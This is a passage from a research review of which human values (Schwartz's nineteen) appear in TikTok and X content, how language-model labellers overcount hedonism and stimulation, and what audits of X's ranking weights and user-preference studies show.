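| Self-directed action | 26% | 41% |
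| Stimulation | 25% | 61% |
| Self-directed thought | 23% | 15% |
| Caring | 21% | 16% |
| Resources | 20% | 12% |
| Hedonism | 17% | 69% |
| Dependability | 16% | 15% |
| Humility | 7% | 3% |

These shares are approximate and are calculated from the models' accuracy scores. One model, Longformer, appears to have flagged every video for each of these values, so its precision (the fraction of its flags that matched the coders' marks) is the share of all videos that endorse the value. Gemini's figures are that share multiplied by Gemini's recall (the fraction of endorsing videos that it found) and divided by Gemini's precision.

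Coders found achievement in more than a third of the TikTok videos, more than any other value. Stimulation and self-directed action each appear in about a quarter. Hedonism appears in about one in six, slightly less often than caring. Universal concern, tolerance, preservation of nature, tradition, societal security and rule conformity each appear in fewer than one in twenty. The videos therefore lean towards self-focused values, especially achievement, but hedonism is not unusually common.

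The coders also recorded when a video contradicted a value, whereas the scoring of X posts did not distinguish contradiction from absence. About 24 per cent of the videos contradict humility, more than three times the share that endorse it. A model trained on such videos would therefore be exposed to far more bragging than modesty.

The choice of videos influenced these results. The researchers selected seven genres popular with young people, including beauty, gaming, crafts, and entertainment and pranks. The seven did not include news, politics or religion, where values such as tradition and societal security would be more likely to appear. Achievement may also be prominent for reasons other than ranking. Starovolsky-Shitrit and colleagues cite an older analysis by Uhls and Greenfield, who found that fame was a prominent value in television shows for 9- to 11-year-olds. Producers and broadcasters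 chose those shows without a personalized feed.

### What changes when a model does the counting

Gemini labelled the same videos with hedonism about four times as often as the coders did and with stimulation about 2.4 times as often, while it missed some of the caring. This moves hedonism from seventh place in the table to first, and stimulation from third to second. The same two values ranked highest when GPT-4o labelled the X feeds.

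Other models made the same mistake. Gemini did somewhat better when it worked directly from the video, but still found hedonism about three times as often as the human coders did, and stimulation about twice as often. Mistral 7B, a small model from a different company, was off by similar amounts. RoBERTa, an older language model trained on the coders' marks, found hedonism only about 1.5 times as often as they did and slightly under-reported stimulation. The tendency therefore seems to come from how general-purpose models interpret the instructions, and training on human judgements removes most of it.

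This doesn't prove that GPT-4o overstated hedonism on X, since GPT-4o is a different model, was used on a different platform, and gave scores on a scale instead of yes-or-no answers. But if it inflated hedonism by a factor of four, the true strength would be about 2.2 instead of 8.86, not far above the average for the social-focus values. The claim that hedonism and stimulation lead would then no longer hold. The claim that personal-focus values dominate X would be weaker but might survive, because the other personal-focus values were also stronger than the social-focus ones.

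### Exciting content and the value of excitement

Stimulation is especially easy to overcount, because a post can be exciting without endorsing excitement as a value. Communication researchers use the term "message sensation value" for how strongly a message's sounds, images and content arouse the senses and emotions. Fast cuts, loud music and surprise endings all raise it. The idea comes from research on anti-drug adverts for young people who seek thrills. Such an advert may use high sensation value to hold their attention while warning them against the thrill of drugs.

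A message can also endorse stimulation while having hardly any sensation value, as when a retired teacher writes, in plain text, that she plans to learn something new every month.

Human coders can distinguish the values a post expresses from how exciting it is to watch. In one tennis video, an influencer swears and giggles as a long run of serves from one of the fastest servers in the sport flies past him. The coders marked achievement and face, but neither stimulation nor hedonism. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues made the same distinction in one of the two examples they scored by hand for GPT-4o. In that post, someone filming civilians under sniper fire describes the danger to everyone there, including the person filming. They gave it 6 for caring and 0 for stimulation, though the post is gripping.

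GPT-4o did not always do the same. It gave a stimulation score of 2 to a breaking-news post about a dispute between Donald Trump and the National Association of Black Journalists over live fact-checking. The post is dramatic, but it doesn't recommend novelty or adventure. The instructions may have contributed, because Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave GPT-4o the short definitions that users of their system saw. The definition of stimulation was "Excitement, stimulation, and change", which could describe an exciting post as easily as a person who wants excitement. The definition of hedonism, which was labeled "Pleasure", was the single word "Hedonism". By contrast, the instructions that Epstein and colleagues wrote for a first screening of posts describe a motive, such as "wanting to have all sorts of new experiences".

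Raters face the same ambiguity. Epstein and colleagues looked for the pairs of a post and a value on which people disagreed most, and one pair they picked was the post "Couple breaks down when their cat returns after going missing" and the value of stimulation. The post is emotional, but whether it expresses excitement as a value depends on how the rater understands the question.

Posts that win attention tend to have high sensation value, so a labelling model that treats an exciting form as a value in the message will find that popular posts endorse stimulation. This error would bias the results towards what critics of engagement ranking expect. Researchers could check for it by having people rate the same posts for both properties and seeing which ratings the model's labels follow. The difference matters a great deal when a language model is trained on transcripts, because they leave out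 the fast cuts and music and the model can learn only from what people say.

But Gemini also overcounted stimulation when it worked from written scripts, so visual excitement can't fully explain its errors on TikTok. The scripts were flawed too. In one comic video, editing made an influencer who was pretending to drive appear to float around the room and bump into things, but the script didn't mention the floating.

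### How well people and models agree

Counting values also depends on whether labellers see the same values in a post. Epstein and colleagues collected 32,370 ratings, each covering all nineteen values in one post, from people who had completed a short training course and passed a test on it. The researchers ranked the values in a post by each person's scores and measured how well two people's rankings matched, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average was 0.201 between two people and 0.165 between a person and GPT-4o.

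Many of the raters' disagreements are reasonable. One post describes an American football player who thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One rater thought it was about thanking those who inspire us, which suggests caring and dependability. Another wrote, "It is about his success." For a post about getting the nice plates out for the holidays, raters disagreed about whether it expressed stimulation and whether it expressed hedonism.

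For eight of the nineteen values, including stimulation and achievement, how strongly raters held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their values onto what they read. Republicans were also more likely than others to see stimulation and hedonism. Raters who value stimulation might therefore count more of it than cautious raters would in the same posts.

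Jahanbakhsh and colleagues got their more favourable result for GPT-4o by measuring how far each label was from the consensus, the average human rating of that value in that post. The next table gives those errors for single values, in points on the 0–6 scale. Its last column shows a version of GPT-4o that Epstein and colleagues trained further on 600 posts that raters largely agreed about. They tested it on a separate set of posts, so its errors are only roughly comparable with those in the other columns.

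| Value | One person | GPT-4o | GPT-4o after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | 0.93 | 1.05 | 0.73 |
| Hedonism | 1.23 | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| Achievement | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Personal security | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Caring | 1.62 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| All nineteen values | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues name stimulation, hedonism and achievement as the values on which GPT-4o did worse than a person. But their detailed results show that it did better than a person on hedonism, by 0.21 points, and worse on personal security.

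The two studies can both be right, partly because they compared GPT-4o with different things. A model can come close to the average rating and still agree poorly with each individual rater. Suppose four people rate a post's humility at 0, 0, 4 and 6, for an average of 2.5. A model that answers 2 misses that average by only 0.5, while each person's rating differs from the mean of the other three by 3.3 points on average. The model does far better than any of them by this measure, but it still differs from every person's rating by at least 2 points.

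Small differences in scores also barely change the average difference but can sharply lower the rank correlation. Suppose one person gives a post 1 for tradition and 0 for everything else, while another gives it 1 for caring and 0 for everything else. They agree on 17 of the 19 values, and their average difference is only 0.11 points. But they rank different values highest, so their rank correlation is slightly below zero. If both had given 0 for everything, the rank correlation could not have counted their agreement, because identical scores have no order to compare. For this reason, Epstein and colleagues describe their statistic as very conservative and use it to compare labellers, not to judge how good any of them is. The prompts differed too. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave GPT-4o two scored examples, while Epstein and colleagues gave it none.

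Average error, by contrast, can make a labeller look better than it is. People gave an average stimulation rating of only 0.58 to posts that the first screening had not flagged for stimulation. Someone who scored all those posts 0 without reading them would miss the consensus by 0.58 on average, less than any error in the stimulation row of the table. An error of around 1 is therefore weak evidence that a model can find the posts that express a value.

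The posts that GPT-4o flagged in the screening, with a score of 4 or more, provide better evidence. People rated these posts higher than the rest on 18 of the 19 values, so the model's flags partly agreed with human judgment. For hedonism, the average human rating was 2.5 in flagged posts and 1.0 in the others. For stimulation and achievement, it was only about 1.2 in flagged posts, compared with 0.6 and 0.5 in the others, so people saw much less of these two values in the flagged posts than the model did. Part of the difference may come from the screening instructions, which told the model to count posts that oppose a value as well as posts that support it.

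In a count of values across thousands of posts, the direction of the labeller's errors matters more than their size. Errors that are too high as often as too low cancel out, but if the labeller nearly always overrates hedonism, a larger sample won't correct the total. Average error doesn't show direction, so it can't rule out that values were overcounted on X, as they were on TikTok. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues could resolve this by reporting GPT-4o's average score for each value alongside the average human rating of the same posts.

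In another experiment, they checked the labels indirectly by showing 141 people two versions of their own X feed. One was in X's order, and the other started with the posts GPT-4o had scored highest on a value the person cared about. When asked which feed contained more of that value, people were right 76 per cent of the time, well above chance, so the labels correspond to something ordinary users notice. They were right 90 per cent of the time for caring and 87 per cent for achievement, but only 69 per cent for hedonism and 67 per cent for stimulation. Only 18 people were tested on stimulation, so that last figure could be due to chance.

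Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the ordinary feed may already be so full of values such as stimulation that adding more makes little difference. If so, the experiment supports the high scores for hedonism and stimulation. But users could also have failed to recognize the feed GPT-4o built because its criteria for stimulation differed from theirs. Interpersonal conformity had the lowest recognition rate, at 47 per cent. It belongs to the social-focus group of values, which was weak in ordinary feeds, so that result is probably not explained by a feed already full of it.

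Further training on human ratings raised the correlation between GPT-4o's rankings and individual people's to 0.294, higher than the correlation between people. When Epstein and colleagues also used each person's answers to 25 sample questions to predict how that person would rate a post, the correlation rose to 0.334. That is still low, which raises the question of whose perception should count. Using a single set of labels for everyone means adopting a typical American rater's reading of a post and counting other readings as errors.

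The human-rated posts can't be used to count how often each value appears on X, because the researchers deliberately over-sampled posts that seemed to express rare values so they would have enough examples. They had also discarded more than a third of the public posts they collected as too hard to understand, along with sexual and violent ones. A fair count would need people to rate a random sample of posts.

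### Other lists of values

The Schwartz values were not designed for social media, as Starovolsky-Shitrit and colleagues acknowledge, and a list made for surveys may leave out things that matter online. Trillò, Scharlach and colleagues (2021), at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, started instead from the words users attach to posts. In *What Does #Freedom Look Like?*, they chose 20 widely used Instagram hashtags that name values and collected the top 100 posts for each. Nineteen of the 20 hashtags had their own recognizable visual style.

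The sample shows how popular pictures depict abstract values, but it can't show which values are most common, because every hashtag contributed 100 posts. Popular posts can distort a value even when it appears often. If the top posts about freedom mostly showed empty beaches, a model trained on them would associate freedom more readily with holidays than with voting. Several of the same researchers have since proposed a framework for studying how people express values on social media. Starovolsky-Shitrit and colleagues recommend it as a complement to Schwartz's.

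Asking users which values they see on social networks gives different results. *Social networks and perceived values* describes 14 focus groups with 83 adolescents and young people in the Basque Country, Catalonia and the Balearic Islands. The researchers used the Hall-Tonna model, another list of values, to sort the participants' comments and identify which values they perceived when using networks such as YouTube and Instagram. Girls mentioned friendship most often, and boys mentioned fun.

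Fun is close to hedonism, but friendship belongs with caring and dependability, on the side of the circle that was very weak in the X feeds. Both findings could be true, because people can experience friendship by exchanging messages and comments with people they know, even when no post mentions it. Public posts that a developer collects for training would contain the fun but leave out much of the friendship.

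## What ranking algorithms add and remove

The values in popular posts reflect both what people chose to post and what an algorithm did with it, and counting those values can't separate the two. Researchers separate them with an audit, which compares the algorithm's output with a baseline, ideally the posts people would have seen without it. Most of the audits below measured politics, hostility or popularity, but an audit of X published in August 2026 measured all nineteen Schwartz values. It found only limited support for the idea that ranking favours pleasure, thrills and success.

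### How an audit isolates the algorithm

A good baseline accounts for users' own choices. If angry posts get more likes than calm ones, the algorithm may have spread them further, or users may have followed angry accounts. Many earlier studies couldn't tell these explanations apart because they ignored whom each user followed, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023).

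A browser extension can control for whom a user follows by recording two feeds from the same account, such as the ranked For You feed and the Following feed on X. The user's tastes and follows are the same for both feeds, so if a followed account's posts about tradition reach For You more often than its posts about caring, the user's choice of accounts can't explain the difference.

The Following feed, though, leaves out the posts in the inventory from accounts the user doesn't follow. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X gathers a few thousand candidate posts for each request, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. Outsiders never see the candidates that X rejects. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"), reports that X drops posts more than 48 hours old, so for someone who follows thousands of accounts, an extension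 that saved only the last hour of the Following feed would miss most of the candidates. Browser extensions also don't record what people read in the phone app.

The algorithm may also have influenced whom people follow. In a randomized experiment on X, people who got the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, according to Nature Asia (2026). An audit would then count posts from those accounts as part of the person's inventory and understate the algorithm's total effect.

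Automated accounts give researchers more control. A program poses as a user and follows a script, so two accounts can differ in a single habit, such as how long they watch each video. But the program has no values, so it can't show whether a feed matches a user's values, and few real people behave like a script that watches every clip for exactly 15 seconds. Platforms may also treat new accounts differently. X's code includes a setting, off by default, that would remove almost all strangers' posts from a new user's feed. Refreshing the feed quickly also provides little new data, because X can reuse the same scored posts for three minutes.

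Researchers can also ask people to download and donate their viewing histories. These records can cover months of ordinary phone use, which an extension or a script would miss. They usually list only what the platform showed, so researchers can see which values appeared but not whether the algorithm amplified them. People willing to donate their histories may also differ from other users.

### Which values X amplified

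Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used the browser-extension design in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (2026). In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 active X users in the United States, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. The participants reported their values and let the extension record their For You and Following feeds. The researchers used the method from *Whose Values?* to train a language model on human ratings, then had it score the posts for all nineteen values. This training should make the model less likely than an untrained one to rate posts as hedonistic when people don't.

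The researchers estimated how the values expressed in posts from followed accounts related to the posts' promotion into For You. A positive coefficient in the table means the algorithm was more likely to promote posts expressing that value, and a negative one means it was less likely to.

| Level | Values | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the circle | Individualist (openness to change and self-enhancement) | +0.023 |
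| | Collectivist (conservation and self-transcendence) | +0.002 |
| Four groups | Conservation | +0.133 |
| | Openness to change | +0.034 |
| | Self-enhancement | −0.036 |
| | Self-transcendence | −0.054 |
| Single values | Rule conformity | +0.023 |
| | Societal security | +0.021 |
| | Tradition | +0.017 |
| | Preservation of nature | −0.003 |
| | Universal concern | −0.006 |
| | Dependability | −0.009 |
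| | Caring | −0.012 |

Preservation of nature belongs to self-transcendence, not to conservation.

The table is weak evidence that X rewards self-interest, because the tilt towards individualist values depends heavily on how the values are grouped. In the first two rows, engagement ranking seems to favour individualist values, and the difference between the rows is statistically significant. Among the four narrower groups, however, Conservation, a collectivist group, has by far the largest coefficient, and the two individualist groups moved in opposite directions by almost the same amount. A simple average of the group coefficients would reverse the tilt, with about −0.001 for the individualist groups and +0.039 for the collectivist ones, although coefficients at different levels needn't average out, because values overlap within posts.

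The article's main text gives no separate figures for stimulation, hedonism or achievement, which appear only as points on a chart. As a group, openness to change, which includes stimulation and which Schwartz groups with hedonism, rose slightly. Self-enhancement, which includes achievement, fell, though achievement itself could have risen while the two kinds of power in that group fell. None of the three values was amplified the most, since Epstein and colleagues found the highest amplification among conservation values. The results are consistent with a small boost to excitement and pleasure but give no evidence of a boost to success.

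The statistical method also limits what the audit can show about any single value. Because neighbouring values often appear in the same post, the researchers first compressed the nineteen scores into four principal components, combined scores that preserved 90 per cent of the variation. They estimated amplification for those four and converted the results back into nineteen coefficients, so each coefficient is a mixture of the same four estimates. If X amplified stimulation differently from the values that usually accompany it, this method could miss much of the difference.

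Timing also matters because the researchers collected the feeds in the last weeks before a presidential election, when crime and border security were campaign issues. An angry post about shoplifters can express both rule conformity and societal security. The main regressions include value scores and adjust for each user, but they don't control for anger or topic. So the algorithm may have favoured arguments, many of which happened to be about law and order that autumn.

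### Why feeds can still be full of pleasure and excitement

These results are compatible with Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' finding that hedonism and stimulation were the strongest values in For You feeds, because their scores measured how present each value was, not how much the algorithm amplified it. Hedonism can be the strongest value in a feed because it is the strongest in the pool of available posts, even while the algorithm gives its largest boosts to rarer values such as tradition.

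If this explanation is right, a developer who collected unranked posts from followed accounts would get posts that express somewhat more caring and somewhat less law and order, but still plenty of hedonism.

Strangers' posts might provide another explanation. Epstein and colleagues estimated amplification only among posts from followed accounts, whereas the feeds that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues scored also included posts from other accounts. Someone who follows relatives and local journalists may also see clips of ski jumps from people they have never heard of. If X chooses strangers' posts largely because they are exciting, Epstein and colleagues' audit would miss that amplification. According to Antipov, X multiplies the scores of such posts by 0.75, which makes them less likely to reach the feed but doesn't exclude them. Scoring strangers' posts separately and comparing them with a random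 sample of public posts would show how much pleasure and excitement they add.

The labels could also account for part of the difference. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used GPT-4o without further training, and general-purpose models have found far more hedonism in TikTok videos than human coders did. An audit is less vulnerable to this error, because a model that doubles every hedonism score does so for promoted and unpromoted posts alike and won't make hedonism look amplified. The error matters only if the model overrates promoted posts more than others, for instance by mistaking a dramatic style for an endorsement of excitement.

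### Whether ranking fits people's own values

In the audit, Epstein and colleagues also tested whether X shows people more of the values they care about. They ranked each participant's values by questionnaire answers and compared that ranking with two others, one by how often each value appeared in posts from accounts the participant followed and one by how much X amplified it. A negative correlation means that values ranked high in one list tend to rank low in the other.

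| Order compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency in posts from followed accounts | No party difference | No party difference | 0.302 |
| Amplification by X | −0.229 | −0.041 | −0.150 |
| Amplification by X, in a repeat of the study | −0.199 | 0.037 | |
| What users thought X amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 | |

People tend to follow accounts that express their values, and the algorithm then shifts the mix away from those values. The feed as a whole may still resemble the person's priorities, since a modest shift needn't cancel the effect of choosing which accounts to follow. Users didn't fully notice the shift. Users in both parties thought that X's amplification matched their values slightly, but the measured correlation between the two was negative.

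The researchers preregistered the repeat study. It confirmed the gap between the parties and the misfit for Democrats, but the Republican correlation turned slightly positive. The results therefore support the claim that X's ranking suited Democrats' values worse than Republicans', but not the claim that it worked against everyone's values.

A negative correlation doesn't require the algorithm to learn what each person dislikes. Epstein and colleagues describe correlating each person's values with "the amplification coefficient for each value". If that coefficient is the same for everyone, an algorithm that treats all users alike would still look misaligned for most of them, because most people care a lot about caring and little about tradition. The seven values with published coefficients show how this works:

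| Value | Order of amplification by X | Typical person's order | Order for someone who puts tradition first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule conformity | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Societal security | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Tradition | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Preservation of nature | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Universal concern | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Dependability | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Caring | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| **Correlation with X's order** | | **−0.82** | **0.50** |

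The third column follows the international survey of values, and the last column is invented. Both correlations are much stronger than the ones in the study, partly because these seven values include the ones X amplified most. But the same ranking conflicts with one person's priorities and fits the other's. If Republicans give more weight to tradition and order, part of the party gap would appear even if X personalized nothing.

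### How replies could pull a feed away from people's values

Epstein and colleagues propose a more personal explanation, which depends on the difference between liking a post and answering it. For 24 hours after collecting the feeds, they recorded which posts participants liked, reposted or replied to. They then compared the values associated with each reaction to the participants' own:

| Reaction | Democrats | Republicans |
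|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Like | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Reply | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People like and repost posts that fit their values, but their replies are barely related to that fit, and for Democrats the relationship is slightly negative. This may be because people sometimes engage more with political content they disagree with, a "confrontation effect" described in earlier research that Epstein and colleagues cite.

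The proposed loop runs as follows:

1. A cyclist sees a post demanding that the city remove its bike lanes, and replies to object.
2. X's model learns that this person replies to such posts and predicts more replies to similar ones.
3. The ranking formula gives a predicted reply a large weight, so similar posts rise in the cyclist's feed.
4. The cyclist sees more of them and objects again, which strengthens the prediction.

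Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded reactions, so the loop depends on the third step. In the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply weighed up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Likes, the most common reaction, made up at most 93.2 per cent of the total. If X's predictions match how often people react, replies would have added 184 units (27 × 6.8) to the average score for every 93 or fewer from likes, or about twice as much.

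The evidence for the loop is thin, however. The study had 961 reactions with value labels, from 149 participants, and only 6.8 per cent of them, about 65, were replies. Split between two parties, that is too few to be confident that Democrats' replies go to posts that conflict with their values while Republicans' don't. The Knight First Amendment Institute also warned in 2023 that platforms change their ranking weights often, so the figure of 27 may have been out of date by autumn 2024.

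The study was also observational. It did not vary the weight on replies to see whether feeds changed, and Epstein and colleagues write that future work must test the mechanism causally. Ziv Epstein told 404 Media for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that X might have more right-wing content, or that Democrats might be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with. The first possibility has some support, because the values associated with more likes, reposts and replies across the platform fitted Republicans better than Democrats. A model trained on platform-wide engagement could therefore produce a party gap even if no individual's replies affected their own feed.

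Some public accounts claim more than the data support. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* describes users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which contradicts the results for likes and reposts. In an article published by Stuff, three of the researchers called the weight on replies "the smoking gun".

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by lowering the ranking weight on replies for a random half of users. If the misalignment comes from a feedback loop with each user's own replies, it should shrink most among people who reply often. If it comes from other people's replies, it should shrink by about as much for people who never reply.

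### What X says it has changed

X has already changed how it treats replies. In an August 2026 post responding to the study, quoted by 404 Media, the company's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies but wrote, "This is no longer true." According to Bier, the model that predicts replies had contributed most to people seeing ragebait (posts designed to make them angry), and X knew that people who replied angrily were shown more of it. In July the company gave the reply predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", which Bier said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

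Here an insider confirms the third step in the loop, which is better evidence for that step than 65 replies. The claimed improvement is harder to assess because Bier didn't explain how X measured ragebait.

The published code allows a partial check. X released more of its ranking system on 13 August 2026, as Bell (2026) reported for Engadget. An earlier release that January had disappointed researchers, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The August version included the working weights:

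| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Reply to an original post by someone who follows the user back | 20 |
| Sharing the post by copying its link | 20 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that X's boost for friends quadruples the usual weight of 5 by adding 15 to it, not multiplying it by 15. The boost applies only when the two people follow each other and the post is an original, not a reply or a repost.

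For everyone else's posts, X still gives a predicted reply ten times the weight of a predicted like, down from 27 times. The weights alone exaggerate the influence of replies, since rare actions need large weights to affect the score. With the reaction shares from the 2024 audit, replies would now add 10 × 6.8 = 68 units to the score and likes at most 93, so replies would contribute at least 73 per cent as much as likes.

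The negative weights could also weaken the loop. If a user is predicted to argue with a post, the points from that prediction are cancelled once the user is about 12 per cent as likely to press "not interested" as to argue (5 ÷ 43.2 = 0.116). This protects people who dismiss the posts that annoy them, but not those who argue with every provocation and never press the button.

X has kept adjusting the system. Mick read the code in December 2026 and reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight on "not interested" had moved to −55.72. X had also begun labelling posts that fish for replies. According to its description of the label, these posts get no points for predicted replies. Mick couldn't confirm that this rule was active, because the final switch isn't in the public code. Even an active rule would catch "reply if you agree" more easily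 than a sincere opinion that infuriates people.

Epstein and colleagues collected their data almost two years before these changes. The code contains no weight for caring or tradition, so it would take another audit to find out whether either value now does better.

### YouTube, TikTok and Bluesky

Audits of other platforms provide less evidence about values. In *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms*, Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) used an automated browser to study YouTube. They started from Shorts (YouTube's short vertical videos) about the territorial dispute in the South China Sea. For each one, the program opened a new browser in the United States, with no login, history or cookies, and scrolled through the recommendations. It watched each recommended video for 3, 15 or 60 seconds, in case viewing time affected what came next.

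Recommendations for Shorts moved towards more engaging and less diverse content sooner than those for long videos did. Dagtas and colleagues also cite earlier work in which Shorts recommendations drifted from serious subjects to entertainment. That drift fits the idea that short-video feeds favour pleasure and excitement, but to show amplification, researchers would need to compare the recommendations with what is available on the site, not only with the starting videos. Maritime law is a rare subject on YouTube, so starting there and picking videos at random would also lead away from it, probably towards entertainment. The audit measured engagement, emotion and toxicity, none of which distinguishes a video that endorses pleasure from one that is merely popular.

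TikTok's For You feed relies heavily on accounts the viewer doesn't follow, so the browser-extension method would leave out much of what the algorithm chooses. The coded TikTok videos in which achievement was the most common value don't solve this problem, because they came from a list of popular influencers and there was no inventory to compare them with. A random sample of uploads would be a better baseline, if researchers could get one and score it the same way as a real user's feed.

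On Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, researchers compared an engagement-based feed with the site's ordinary mix of posts. MediaCat UK's *Study: Taking the megaphone away from social-media loudmouths* reports that the feed boosted political, moral, emotional and in-group posts by 37 per cent before an election and by 80 per cent afterwards. Another algorithm, which reduced the influence of the loudest users, showed people fewer such posts. If amplification can double around an election, the estimates from X in the autumn of 2024 may not apply to quieter months.

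| Study | Platform | Baseline | What the researchers measured in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | X | Posts from followed accounts | All nineteen Schwartz values |
| *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* | Twitter | Chronological timeline | Anger, hostility to other groups, and whether users wanted the posts |
| Randomized experiment described by Nature Asia | X | Chronological feed | Conservative and activist posts, and news outlets |
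| Dagtas and colleagues | YouTube | Starting videos | Engagement, emotion and toxicity |
| Experiment described by MediaCat UK | Bluesky | The site's usual mix of posts | Political, moral, emotional and in-group language |

Findings about anger or politics don't translate directly into findings about values. An angry post may defend refugees, which expresses universal concern, or demand longer prison sentences, which expresses societal security. A model could therefore learn quite different priorities from two feeds that contain equal amounts of anger.

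## What people say they want, compared with what they click

An audit can show that an algorithm promotes angry posts, but not whether users mind. Someone who follows a blunt columnist may like the angriest columns best and have no way to ask for only those, so an algorithm that picks them out could help that reader. Several groups of researchers have therefore asked people directly what they want. People's answers often differ from what they click, most clearly on politics and news. There is much less evidence on whether people want less pleasure, excitement or success in their feeds.

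### Asking about each tweet

In February 2023, Smitha Milli and five colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm picked for each person and covered the screen so that nobody read them early. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order. For each one, they described the author's emotions and their own, said whether it was political, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter.

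The table shows how the algorithm's picks differed from the newest tweets, measured in standard deviations. A difference of 0.47 is about half the usual variation among the newest tweets. The questions about the other political side applied only to political tweets.

| What participants reported | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
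| Author's hostility to the other political side | | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this one | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Of the political tweets that the algorithm picked, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility to the other side. Among the newest political tweets, the shares were 52 and 38 per cent. The researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets, in case readers had misjudged the people who wrote them, and got similar results.

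Participants did not want the political tweets that the algorithm chose for them. They liked its picks as a whole slightly better than the newest tweets, a tiny difference given how clearly behaviour favours the algorithm. Twitter's own experiments showed that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm orders their feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found in a seven-week experiment that X users also engaged more after a switch from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one.

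The algorithm's non-political picks probably pleased people more than the newest non-political tweets did, since its political picks did worse than the newest political tweets but its picks overall did slightly better. The overall result could also be due to the algorithm showing fewer political tweets. Readers felt happier as well as angrier when they read the algorithm's choices, by 0.12 standard deviations. These results don't suggest that people object when an algorithm promotes jokes or ski jumps, although the researchers didn't measure Schwartz values.

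The participants were younger than the Twitter users in a national election survey and more likely to be Democrats (56 per cent, compared with 43 per cent). They also answered questions about roughly twenty tweets in a row, which is a more deliberate way to read Twitter than usual.

### Ranking by the answers

Milli and her co-authors then tried a feed based on what people said they wanted. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more. The new timeline consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, with ties broken at random.

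This timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost all of that improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The new timeline also did no better than the algorithm's at improving people's opinion of their opponents.

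Part of the problem is that a three-point scale is coarse. If a participant says yes to 14 of the 20 tweets, four of those are left out at random because only ten fit. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the timeline became much less hostile and no longer leaned further towards the reader's own side. The small pool also limited what any ranking could do. Someone might have welcomed a polite tweet from the other party, but the twenty may not have included one, and the algorithm had picked about half of them for engagement.

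Milli and her co-authors discuss earlier Facebook research by Agan and colleagues that found the opposite. Ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, and ranking by stated preference reduced this. People may favour their own race or religion without thinking but favour their own party deliberately. If so, asking them to reflect would remove the first bias from a dataset and leave the second. A model trained on people's answers about tweets would learn that they dislike hostility mainly when it is aimed at them.

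### Setting the values directly

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked people about values instead of individual posts. In July 2025 they gave 250 Americans nineteen sliders, one for each Schwartz value, next to posts from their own For You feeds. Each slider ran from −1 (less of this value) to 1 (more of it). Depending on their group, participants could move up to one, two, three, four, five or all nineteen sliders. The system then scored posts with a weighted sum, as platforms do, but the sliders set the weights and GPT-4o's value labels replaced predicted reactions.

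If someone weights caring at 1 and stimulation at −0.5, a post labelled 4 for caring and 2 for stimulation scores 3 (4 − 1). A clip labelled 6 for stimulation and 0 for everything else scores −3 and moves to the bottom.

The 47 people who could move every slider ended up with feeds in an order almost unrelated to X's. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the two orders with a statistic called Kendall's tau:

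tau = (pairs of posts in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

The average correlation between the two feeds' orders was 0.06, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). This means the feeds ordered about 53 of every 100 pairs of items the same way, barely more than the 50 expected by chance. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see.

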